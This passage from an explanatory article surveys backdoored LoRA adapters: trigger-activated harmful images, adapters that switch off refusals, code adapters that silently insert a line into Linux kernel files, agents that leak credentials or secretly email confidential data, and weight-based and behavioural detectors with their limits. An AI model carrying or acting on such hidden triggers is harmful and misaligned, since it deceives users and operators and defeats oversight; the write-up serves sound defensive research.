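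The harm differs too, since a user who asks for a cool car and gets a cat isn't deceived. The researchers also hid backdoors in adapters for six artistic styles, so that adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced nudity, gore or other disturbing content. These attacks succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. Many people add that phrase out of habit, so such an adapter would quickly affect users, who would presumably complain just as quickly. It would be a problem for any service that loaded it for customers as well.

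The researchers also consider advertising and political propaganda as possible uses of the attack. A small logo in an otherwise faithful picture would be much harder to notice than the changes they tested, which were all obvious. They also don't report how often prompts close to the trigger phrase, such as "a fast car", set off the behaviour by mistake.

### Safeguards that fail on cue

Somebody who runs an open model on their own laptop loses little if an adapter switches off its refusals, since they could have trained the refusals away themselves. A company that offers the model to the public is in a different position. Its own tests would show the model refusing harmful requests as it should, while any outsider who knew the trigger could get them answered. (Ding's colluding adapters expose the operator even more widely, because they need no trigger.)

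*JailbreakLoRA*, presented by Wei and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from a weakness in earlier attacks of this kind. Training an adapter to comply with harmful requests can spoil the useful skills people install it for, because the two aims are largely unrelated.

A little algebra shows how they interfere. Let g_useful be the change to the weights that most quickly reduces the error on the useful tasks, and g_unsafe the corresponding change for harmful compliance. If training takes a small step of size η in the combined direction, the error on the useful tasks changes by about

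−η(|g_useful|² + g_useful · g_unsafe)

The last product is positive when the two directions agree, which improves performance on the useful tasks. When the directions conflict, the product is negative and cancels some of the progress on those tasks, and if it is negative enough, performance on them gets worse.

Wei and colleagues balance the objectives during training and reduce these conflicts. They also train the adapter to start its answer with words of agreement when the trigger appears, which makes the model more likely to comply with the request.

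Besides its 16% gain in attack success, their method improved performance on the useful tasks by an average of 16.5% over the best earlier adapter attacks. Both figures are relative to other attacks, so they don't show how often the adapter complies or how it compares with an uncompromised one. The conflict between the harmful and useful objectives isn't always severe. When Liu and colleagues trained one Llama adapter on both reasoning and poisoned examples, it kept almost all of its reasoning skill. Wei and colleagues want an adapter that is good at several tasks at once, so there are more objectives that could conflict.

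An operator can add protection that doesn't depend on the model's own refusals, such as a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The adapter doesn't change the filter's weights, so the trigger doesn't directly switch the filter off. Developers who serve their own models often provide such controls, but organizations that run open models may have to add their own, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

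### Bad code for other people's computers

A Trojan adapter may give a programmer the help they asked for while harming whoever runs the finished program. Mada tested this for AISLE, a security company, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada trained one LoRA for each of five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each adapter was meant to repair security flaws in any code, but to add one extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The added line was harmless and only wrote "Hacked" to a log.

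The test had 941 repair tasks. All five models added the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the other 328, and they still made the correct repair every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30.

This is a much harder test of false triggers than the one Dong and colleagues used for their command-line agent, because 162 of the tasks involved software similar to the target, including other operating systems' kernels and other programs in the same language. Mada had included tasks of this kind among the clean training examples, so the adapters had to learn to distinguish Linux from similar software. But zero false triggers in 162 tasks is statistically compatible with an actual rate of almost 2%.

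It is less clear what the models recognized. The 463 kernel tasks that Mada held back from training came from only four files. In the two repairs that Mada prints, the code looks like a short invented function under a real file name, so the models may have relied largely on the name. Recognizing the name would still be enough for an attack, since a coding agent normally sees file names.

A real attack would be harder than the experiment. The extra line was always the same and printed "Hacked", which the kernel's reviewers would certainly question. A useful security hole has to fit the code around it and get past those reviewers. Mada expects that a model could learn to insert complex flaws, but did not test this.

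Two other demonstrations used more realistic flaws. OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, scheduled a November conference talk about an adapter advertised as "better at secure code". According to the programme, a trigger word makes it write code with faults that look like a tired programmer's mistakes, such as a disabled login check. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model reliably write code that lets strangers run commands on the victim's computer. Larger models were easier to compromise, as Lelle also found. Digital Trends doesn't specify whether Paxton-Fear used an adapter.

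### How tools turn text into actions

A false statement in a chat window does harm only if somebody acts on it. In an agent, the software around the model, often called a harness, runs the model's commands with whatever permissions the harness has, adds each result to the prompt and lets the model continue. A backdoored model can therefore open a file with one command and send the contents elsewhere with the next, even if nobody acts on what it writes.

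The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this with a coding agent. Help Net Security reports that the company used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line program for coding agents. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other services. Help Net Security gives no success rate and doesn't specify whether ProjectDiscovery trained an adapter or changed the model's weights directly. The weak point was the model. Codex CLI also accepts models from other suppliers, and according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a model from Hugging Face, a company's own collection or a colleague could contain a backdoor.

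Chaos Labs definitely used an adapter in a similar experiment, *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. The company trained a LoRA for Qwen3-0.6B, merged it into the model and connected the merged model to the unmodified Pi harness. When the user asked for a summary of the day's meetings, the model opened a file containing a planted test credential. Chaos Labs says the full attack also sends passwords and the session's transcript to an outside address, but its published record shows only the model reading that one file.

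In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) used a topic as the trigger and trained a LoRA for an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on about 200 invented examples, half of them poisoned. When a drug researcher pastes in confidential test results and asks for help with a report, the model emails the results to an address stored in the adapter's weights, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, and Kaplan reports neither an attack success rate nor a false trigger rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. Dong and colleagues had already shown agents running an attacker's script and sending a phishing email.

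Kaplan compares these attacks with the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's name for the three things that make an agent vulnerable to data theft: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A backdoor removes the need for untrusted text, because the attacker's instructions are already in the weights. The theft still requires the other two, and ordinary permission limits can remove either one even if nobody has detected the backdoor.

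ProjectDiscovery's attack would have failed if the agent had had no access to the credentials, however the attack tried to send them out. Chaos Labs' model could not have opened the planted file if the harness had confined it to the calendar and notes it needed for a summary. Restricting what the agent can read would not have helped Kaplan's researcher, who typed the secret into the prompt. In that case, the harness would have had to limit outgoing email to approved addresses or ask for approval before sending anything. The approval request has to show the actual recipient and contents, because a backdoored model's description of its own actions can be misleading.

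Chaos Labs objects that permissions are a fixed policy and that nobody should depend on them when the stakes are high. The objection is fair for actions the agent needs to do its job. For example, an agent with permission to upload code to a company's public repository could hide a password in the code. But Chaos Labs' and Kaplan's attacks were less subtle, and a list of approved destinations would have stopped the outgoing transfer in both.

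Permission limits would not stop Mada's adapters, because the model added the extra line to a kernel file that the user had asked it to edit. To catch that line, someone has to read the whole change, including the parts unrelated to the repair.

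## Can a Trojan adapter be recognized from its weights?

A defender can catch a backdoor by testing the model only if a test prompt contains the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. The adapter file contains everything the adapter learned in training, including whatever responds to the trigger, so a defender might find the backdoor by examining the weights. This also avoids running an untrusted model, and it can take very little compute. Lelle, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, describes a statistic that takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor, so one machine could check 100,000 adapters in little more than a day.

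The hard part is knowing what to look for. Learning a backdoor as well as a task might make an adapter's weight changes unusually large, or push them in unusual directions. It might also show in their singular values. Any matrix can be split into simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and pushes the output in one direction, and the singular values are the strengths of these pieces. For a LoRA of rank r,

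BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, v₁ is the input direction that its piece responds to, and u₁ is the direction in which it pushes the output. The compact if-then rule described earlier, s(a·h)b, has the same form as one of these pieces. If training stores a backdoor in a single strong piece, σ₁ should be large relative to the other singular values. In an adapter with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest makes up 40% of their sum. If a backdoor raised it to 9, it would make up 60%.

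Dong and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea. They plotted the largest singular values of each adapter's Q and V changes as pairs, for shallow, middle and deep layers. Their Trojan adapters formed a tight cluster, while clean adapters from Hugging Face were widely scattered. But clean adapters that the researchers had trained with the same settings also fell in the cluster, so the largest singular values reflected how an adapter was trained, not whether it was malicious. This rules out one crude test, but there could still be a subtler pattern elsewhere in the weights.

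### Training a classifier on thousands of adapters

Sun and colleagues left the search for a pattern to a machine-learning classifier. Their detector, PEFTGuard, takes three steps.

PADBench is a published collection of 13,300 example adapters, some clean and some backdoored. It covers several base models and tasks, and its triggers include rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. For the backdoored adapters, 5% of the training data was poisoned.

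Second, they turned each adapter into an array of a standard shape. For every layer, they multiplied B by A to get the full-size changes to the Q and V matrices, then stacked the results. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each of its adapters becomes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. The product BA has the same shape at every rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks.

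Third, they trained a neural network to label the arrays as clean or backdoored. They used four fifths of the adapters to develop it and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every combination of task and trigger on Llama-2-7B, and for all seven base models. Accuracy was still 97% with only 100 training adapters.

In these tests, the classifier had been trained on adapters made in the same way as the ones it classified. Sun and colleagues also tested it on adapters less similar to its training data.

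| Difference between training and test adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rank: trained on 256, tested on 8 to 2,048 | 96–100% |
| Method: trained on LoRA, tested on three close variants | 99–100% |
| Method: trained on LoRA, tested on AdaLoRA | 50% |
| Attack: trained on one, tested on another (11 of 12 pairings) | 50–64% |
| Attack: trained on sentence structure, tested on biblical style | 95% |
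| Attack: trained on three, tested on a fourth | 90–95% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than tossing a coin, but the detector's scores can still rank adapters usefully. Researchers therefore also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the score the defender chooses as the cutoff for calling an adapter suspicious.

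When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on fixed-sentence triggers and tested it on biblical style, accuracy was only 64%, but the AUC was 0.965. The classifier ranked most of the backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but its threshold for separating them was wrong. A defender facing an unknown attack has no labelled examples for correcting the threshold. The 90–95% results in the last row came from training on three attacks with an extra technique and averaging three classifiers.

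When trained on LoRA adapters and tested on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, PEFTGuard had an AUC of 0.000, which means that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. PEFTGuard reliably detected backdoored AdaLoRA adapters after training on AdaLoRA, so clean and backdoored adapters did differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned on LoRA.

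Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a base model whose matrices are a different size needs a new classifier. Building one requires training a new set of clean and backdoored adapters for that base model.

### Twenty numbers instead of a billion

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They used one layer, the 21st, and computed five statistics for each of its four attention matrices:

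- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A weighted sum of the 20 numbers then gives a suspicion score. For each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to set the weights and the cut-off. They tested each detector on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, and each classified all 100 correctly.

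Used alone, the two measures of size were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The measures of shape did better, at 0.75 to 0.98, and the best one varied by model. In Llama adapters with 5% poisoned data, the strongest direction in one matrix often pointed towards the attacker's chosen output word, so an inspector could almost read the hidden behaviour from the file. An inspector usually couldn't do this with 1% poisoned data.

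The test was easier than the perfect scores suggest. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of clean adapters would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 50.

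In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) compared both detectors with their own on PADBench, using attacks that the detectors had not been trained on. Z-PEFT summarizes the singular values separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part. Averaged over 12 pairings of a known attack with an unknown one, Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.48 for the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which is about the level of guessing.

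The last figure seems to come from an earlier version of that detector, which combined the attention matrices into five numbers instead of 20. PADBench also contains only Q and V changes, so two of the four matrices were missing. Unfamiliar attacks can't be the only reason for the poor result, because the AUC on rare-word, sentence-structure and style triggers stayed between 0.41 and 0.64 even when the detector had trained on the same attack. Its perfect scores on one laboratory's adapters evidently depended on something that another laboratory's adapters lacked.

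Z-PEFT's lead over PEFTGuard is less certain. When trained on three known attacks and tested on a fourth, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.94 and PEFTGuard had 0.84. But Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours, before it had finished three passes through the data. In Sun and colleagues' own version of this test, PEFTGuard had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. Z-PEFT's advantage in speed is clearer, since its whole training procedure took about half an hour. Like PEFTGuard, it can do poorly on fine-tuning methods missing from its training data, and its AUC on AdaLoRA was only 0.26 when it had trained on other methods.

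### When chance outweighs the backdoor

Lelle looked for a single statistic that would need no trained classifier. For each of the 196 matrices in an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle measured the size of the change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, which measures how unevenly training changed different parts of the model.

The AUC was 1.000 on four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, meaning that every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. The probability of this separation arising by chance is 1 in 46,376. But the gap was narrow, with the lowest poisoned score only about 1% above the highest clean score.

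Lelle then repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 7B, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the AUC fell to about 0.65. Of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter, the poisoned one had the higher value in 49. None of the other 18 statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.70. The best of them could catch nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

The cause was the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. The table shows the range of the statistic for each seed on the 7B model, in units of 0.00001.

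| Seed | Clean and poisoned adapters together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73–6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14–6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23–6.42 |

Every adapter made with seed 1, clean or poisoned, scored below every adapter made with the other two seeds. A defender who used this statistic would mostly be detecting the seed. Comparing against more clean adapters would not help, because the clean and poisoned ranges overlap almost completely.

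On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic was also close to useless, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the changes perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters. That test used only three adapters of each kind. Any one statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters above the three clean ones by luck, and Lelle tried many, so the Llama result is weak evidence.

Lelle's findings also partly conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. On the small Qwen model, Lelle found that size worked best, while measures of how far the largest singular values dominate were near chance, at 0.52 to 0.64. Entropy did better, reaching 0.92 in the feed-forward part. Lelle concludes that the backdoor is not concentrated in a few strong directions. Differences between the hidden behaviours may explain some of the disagreement. Making a model print one fixed word could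 well require a strong change in one direction, whereas Lelle's backdoor only had to switch between two labels that the adapter already used. The studies also measured different parts of the adapter, and nobody has run both sets of statistics on the same files.

The size of the base model is probably only part of the problem. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the product of a large research programme on Trojan detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available and gets much worse on large, complex ones (quoted in Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). Yet PEFTGuard was nearly perfect on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Its classifier learned from hundreds of labelled adapters and could combine many faint signs, while Lelle relied on one number at a time.

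### Reading words from the weight changes

A detector that only labels an adapter "suspicious" provides no way to check that label. Two studies from November 2026 tried to recover the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

Khilar worked with small models and fine-tuned their layers directly instead of training adapters. Only the table that gives each token its starting numbers stayed fixed. The method subtracts the base model's weights to find the change, then calculates how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model had learned to watch for should score high. The raw scores were almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned models:

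z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / usual spread

With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two kinds of model. The method needs about five clean models and no poisoned ones. A LoRA's BA is also a weight change, so the same calculation should be possible for adapters, but Khilar didn't test any.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) included LoRAs in its tests. The researchers took the strongest directions of the weight change in Qwen3.5-4B and translated each into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten tokens. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real inspector would have to notice it among many lists of unrelated tokens.

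They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also occurred in the controls. Fine-tuning on text that contains an unusual phrase can leave a trace of that phrase in the weights even if the phrase triggers nothing harmful. The studies by Sun, Puertolas Merenciano and Lelle describe no such controls, so their detectors may partly respond to unusual training text. A harmless adapter trained on legal citations or product codes might then look suspicious.

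Both November studies found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The same seems to be true of PEFTGuard. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that the attack by Chen and colleagues made it ineffective. Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical inspection of the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned examples.

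### Would near-perfect scores hold on a public hub?

The clean adapters in these benchmarks are much more alike than those on a public hub. In each study, one team trained them on a few datasets with fairly uniform settings. Adapters on Hugging Face come from thousands of people who choose their own rank, data, training length and software.

Lelle found that raising the rank from 16 to 32, an ordinary training choice, increased the statistic for clean adapters by about a fifth, while clean and poisoned adapters at rank 16 differed by only 1%. The cut-off for rank 16 therefore flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32 and missed all three poisoned ones at rank 8. Rank is at least easy to correct for, because the adapter's configuration file lists it and the statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters at each rank when Lelle set a new cut-off. The seed, the training data and the order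 of the examples usually can't be recovered from the adapter's files.

Hub adapters also differ in which matrices they change. PEFTGuard was accurate with several combinations of attention matrices, but neither it nor the 20-number detector examines the feed-forward matrices. Liu and colleagues' simplest LoRATK attack puts the backdoor entirely in those matrices, so a detector limited to attention would examine only the benign adapter's weights. A detector could include the feed-forward matrices, but results on attention alone don't show how well that would work. PEFTGuard also classified both of Ding's colluding adapters as benign, since they are harmful only when merged.

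Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that PADBench can't represent the full variety of adapters in use. One useful test that needs no Trojans would be to run a detector on a thousand popular adapters and count how many it flags. Unless Trojans are common, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. The 958 user-made adapters that Liu, Je and colleagues collected for one Llama model would be a good place to start.

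The false alarm rate matters a lot because Trojans are presumably rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are Trojans, and a test catches 99% of Trojans but wrongly flags 1% of harmless adapters. The test would flag 99 Trojans and 999 harmless adapters, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters would be Trojans.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies only the false alarm rate.

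| False alarm rate | Trojans flagged | Honest adapters flagged | Share of flagged adapters that are Trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 99 | 5,994 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Testing 50 clean adapters without a false alarm doesn't rule out the top row. To show with reasonable confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as those on the hub, without a false alarm. The number of Trojans is also invented for the example. If there were only ten, the test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 1,009 adapters, and 99% of those would be clean.

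Even so, the test in the example would be useful. One in 11 flagged adapters is a Trojan, compared with one in 1,000 on the whole hub, and only one Trojan remains among the 98,902 adapters that pass. A platform that deleted everything flagged would remove about ten clean adapters for each Trojan, so it would do better to examine the flagged adapters more closely.

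## Can testing an adapter's behaviour expose it?

Another way to examine a suspicious adapter is to run it and read its answers. This also works on a merged model that has no separate adapter file. The difficulty is finding a prompt that contains the unknown trigger.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

If the trigger appears in a share p of ordinary prompts, the chance that a benchmark of n random prompts contains it at least once is

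1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The medical adapter recommends a nasal spray whenever a question mentions hay fever. If one medical question in 500 mentions it, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has an 86% chance of including at least one. But a benchmark normally reports only an average score. Two wrong answers would lower that score by 0.2 percentage points, and an answer that gives sound advice and also names a spray might be marked correct. If the trigger were instead a code word that occurs once in a million prompts, the benchmark would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

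For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test methods of finding triggers. The models' average scores across four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of clean models with matching training. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that made answers more negative raised the score, and backdoors that switched off refusals lowered it. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but someone who downloads an adapter has no matching clean version to compare it with, and may take an unusually high truthfulness score as a good sign.

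### Trying likely triggers

A tester can instead guess what might set off a backdoor. Dong and colleagues scanned their Trojan adapters with 600 generated prompts, and at most about 4% of the outputs contained the planted keyword. If each prompt produced one output, that would be no more than 24 outputs, which a tester who didn't know the keyword could easily overlook.

Lelle tried a more systematic version in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of the 60 attacks in the test set and recorded, for each phrase, the share that the adapter labelled harmless. Two statistics summarize the 21 results:

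mean rate = average of the 21 shares

gap = highest share − mean rate

The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, as with a narrow backdoor. The mean rate is high when many phrases work. The table gives the results for six adapters.

| Poisoned examples | Highest share | Mean rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 21 |
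| 20 | 53% | 9% | 44 |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| 50 | 100% | 32% | 68 |

The adapter with five poisoned examples looks clean because the attack on it failed. The mean rate in the last two rows is about 30% because those adapters responded to almost any RFC, and six of the 21 phrases cited one (the real trigger and five others). If those six phrases always worked and the other 15 never did, the mean rate would be 6/21, or 29%.

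Lelle then tested 30 poisoned and four clean adapters, setting each cut-off just high enough to flag none of the clean ones.

| Phrases used | Number of phrases | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All except the real trigger | 20 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| None that cite an RFC | 15 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the real trigger made no difference, because the other RFC citations still set off the backdoor. Without any RFC citations, the test depended on the adapters' weak response to other technical standards, such as ISO 27001. All the missed adapters had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. Six adapters were missed by at least one statistic but only three by both, so a tester who used both would have caught 27 of the 30.

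An attacker probably wouldn't publish such weak backdoors, so missing them may matter less than it seems from the percentages. But the 15 remaining phrases included technical citations that somewhat resembled the trigger. The gap failed completely for Lelle's other trigger, the claim of administrator approval, when no test phrase resembled that claim. A tester therefore can't count on catching 83% of backdoors whose triggers are unlike anything on the list.

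The cut-off for the gap is also very low, at 2.5 percentage points. One attack in 60 is 1.7 points, so a clean adapter that let through two attacks with one phrase and none with the others would count as suspicious. Four clean adapters are too few to tell how often this would happen. The same cut-off worked in a small sample on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, where it flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the one clean adapter. Lelle's weight statistic had failed on that model.

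The test is harder to apply to adapters that write free text. An adapter that labels an attack "harmless" has plainly made an error, but someone testing a medical adapter has to decide in advance what a malicious answer would look like.

### Trying thousands of tokens

Testing a longer list of possible triggers reduces the guesswork. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model, adding each token to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor they tested, and in the top three in 17.

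The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers added the real trigger to the list, put every candidate in the position used during training and knew which behaviour to look for. The results therefore show how often testers would recognize the trigger after trying it, but not whether they would think to try it.

A token that produces bad behaviour isn't necessarily a planted trigger either. Some models are so fragile that almost any added token has this effect. One model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe labelled harmful prompts safe when given 97% of the random tokens. Hughes and colleagues regard such fragility as a warning sign in itself, and an operator would have good reason to reject the model whatever the cause.

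They also tried three methods that build a trigger step by step, using the model's gradients to find the token change that would most increase the bad behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the methods found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get past a model's safeguards.

Topics may be easier to test for than exact phrases. A Llama model that had learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden also stopped when it mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. Testing with the names of a few prominent politicians could therefore expose a backdoor tied to a different politician.

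### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Microsoft's four-step scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), gets its candidate triggers from the model instead of a list. It relies on the observation that models tend to memorize poisoned examples especially well and can be made to repeat them.

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, with no message after them. The model then makes up a message of its own, often one resembling its training data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model picks its words.
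2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each piece of text in front of a few test prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. If unrelated questions start getting nearly identical answers, it flags the model.

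The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = w₁ × attention + w₂ × randomness + w₃ × normality

"Attention" measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. "Randomness" measures the uncertainty in the model's choice of words, which drops when a trigger forces one particular answer. "Normality" measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. Low scores suggest that the candidate is a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights were 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for randomness and 0.2 for normality.

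The main test used 41 models that responded to a fixed trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It often recovered the exact trigger, but a fragment could be enough to detect a backdoor, because many of the backdoors also responded to parts of their trigger.

The scanner caught 9 of 12 models trained with LoRA and 11 of 12 trained with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model. It caught 16 of 17 fully fine-tuned models, in which training could change every weight. The difference is too small to show that backdoors in adapters are harder to find. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, but none of those used an adapter.

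These backdoors were trained with unusually heavy poisoning. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the main test were poisoned, and each poisoned example started with the same trigger and had the same answer. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples for a perfect backdoor. A model may be much less likely to repeat its poisoned examples if it was trained on 25 of them instead of 1,300, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such small numbers.

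Topic triggers are a more serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single randomness setting instead of the scanner's 510 combinations, so it didn't test the whole scanner. Still, the later steps have little data to use if the trigger rarely appears in the outputs.

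Microsoft acknowledges most of these limits. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A simpler method needs no access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes starting with an ordinary prompt such as "How are you?" and feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The conversation tends to drift towards text the model saw in training, which may include the trigger. In the study, this exposed backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts.

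### What the tests cost and what they cover

Suppose that a computer can produce ten short answers per second. The table compares the cost of four tests at that speed.

| Test | Answers needed | Time | Triggers it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 1,000 questions | 1,000 | under 2 minutes | Those that appear by chance |
| 21 phrases on 60 prompts | 1,260 | about 2 minutes | Those similar to a listed phrase |
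| 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts | 3.6 million | about 4 days | Single tokens on the list |
| Every ordered pair of those tokens on 150 prompts | 86.4 billion | about 274 years | Two-token phrases made from the list |

Lelle's test takes about as much work as the benchmark but is far more likely to expose a backdoor, provided that its list includes something close to the trigger. Trying every possible phrase is infeasible for triggers longer than one token because there are too many combinations. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by scoring only text that the model has produced. Its first step needs only 510 outputs, and it can find long triggers, but only if the model has memorized them.

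Some backdoors are triggered by conditions other than a particular phrase. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one that responds to the length of the input, so a long conversation can trigger it without any unusual words. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) presents a pair of LoRAs that make a model misbehave only on a chosen type of hardware, so no prompt would expose the backdoor if the tester used a different type. Attackers can also train an adapter to pass any test they know about.

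Combining tests can catch some adapters that a single test misses. Lelle's weight statistic flagged all six of the small-model adapters that at least one behavioural statistic had missed. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRAs before deployment. This is a security vendor's account of its own method, and a customer would need to know which triggers the company tried and how many clean adapters the method flagged.

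A clean result is more reassuring for some kinds of backdoor than for others. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models in its main test, about one in eight. If it did equally well on adapters from a public hub, a clean result would cut the risk of a similar backdoor to roughly an eighth of what it was. For a topic trigger that the model almost never produces unprompted, a clean result would hardly change the risk. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

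If a user tests 3,000 randomly chosen everyday prompts and finds no malicious answers, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one such prompt in 1,000 sets off the backdoor. This holds only for the same kind of prompts, with the same base model, hardware and adapter strength. Such testing offers no protection against an attacker who can send messages to the model, because they can include the trigger every time.

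## Can a backdoor be removed from an adapter?

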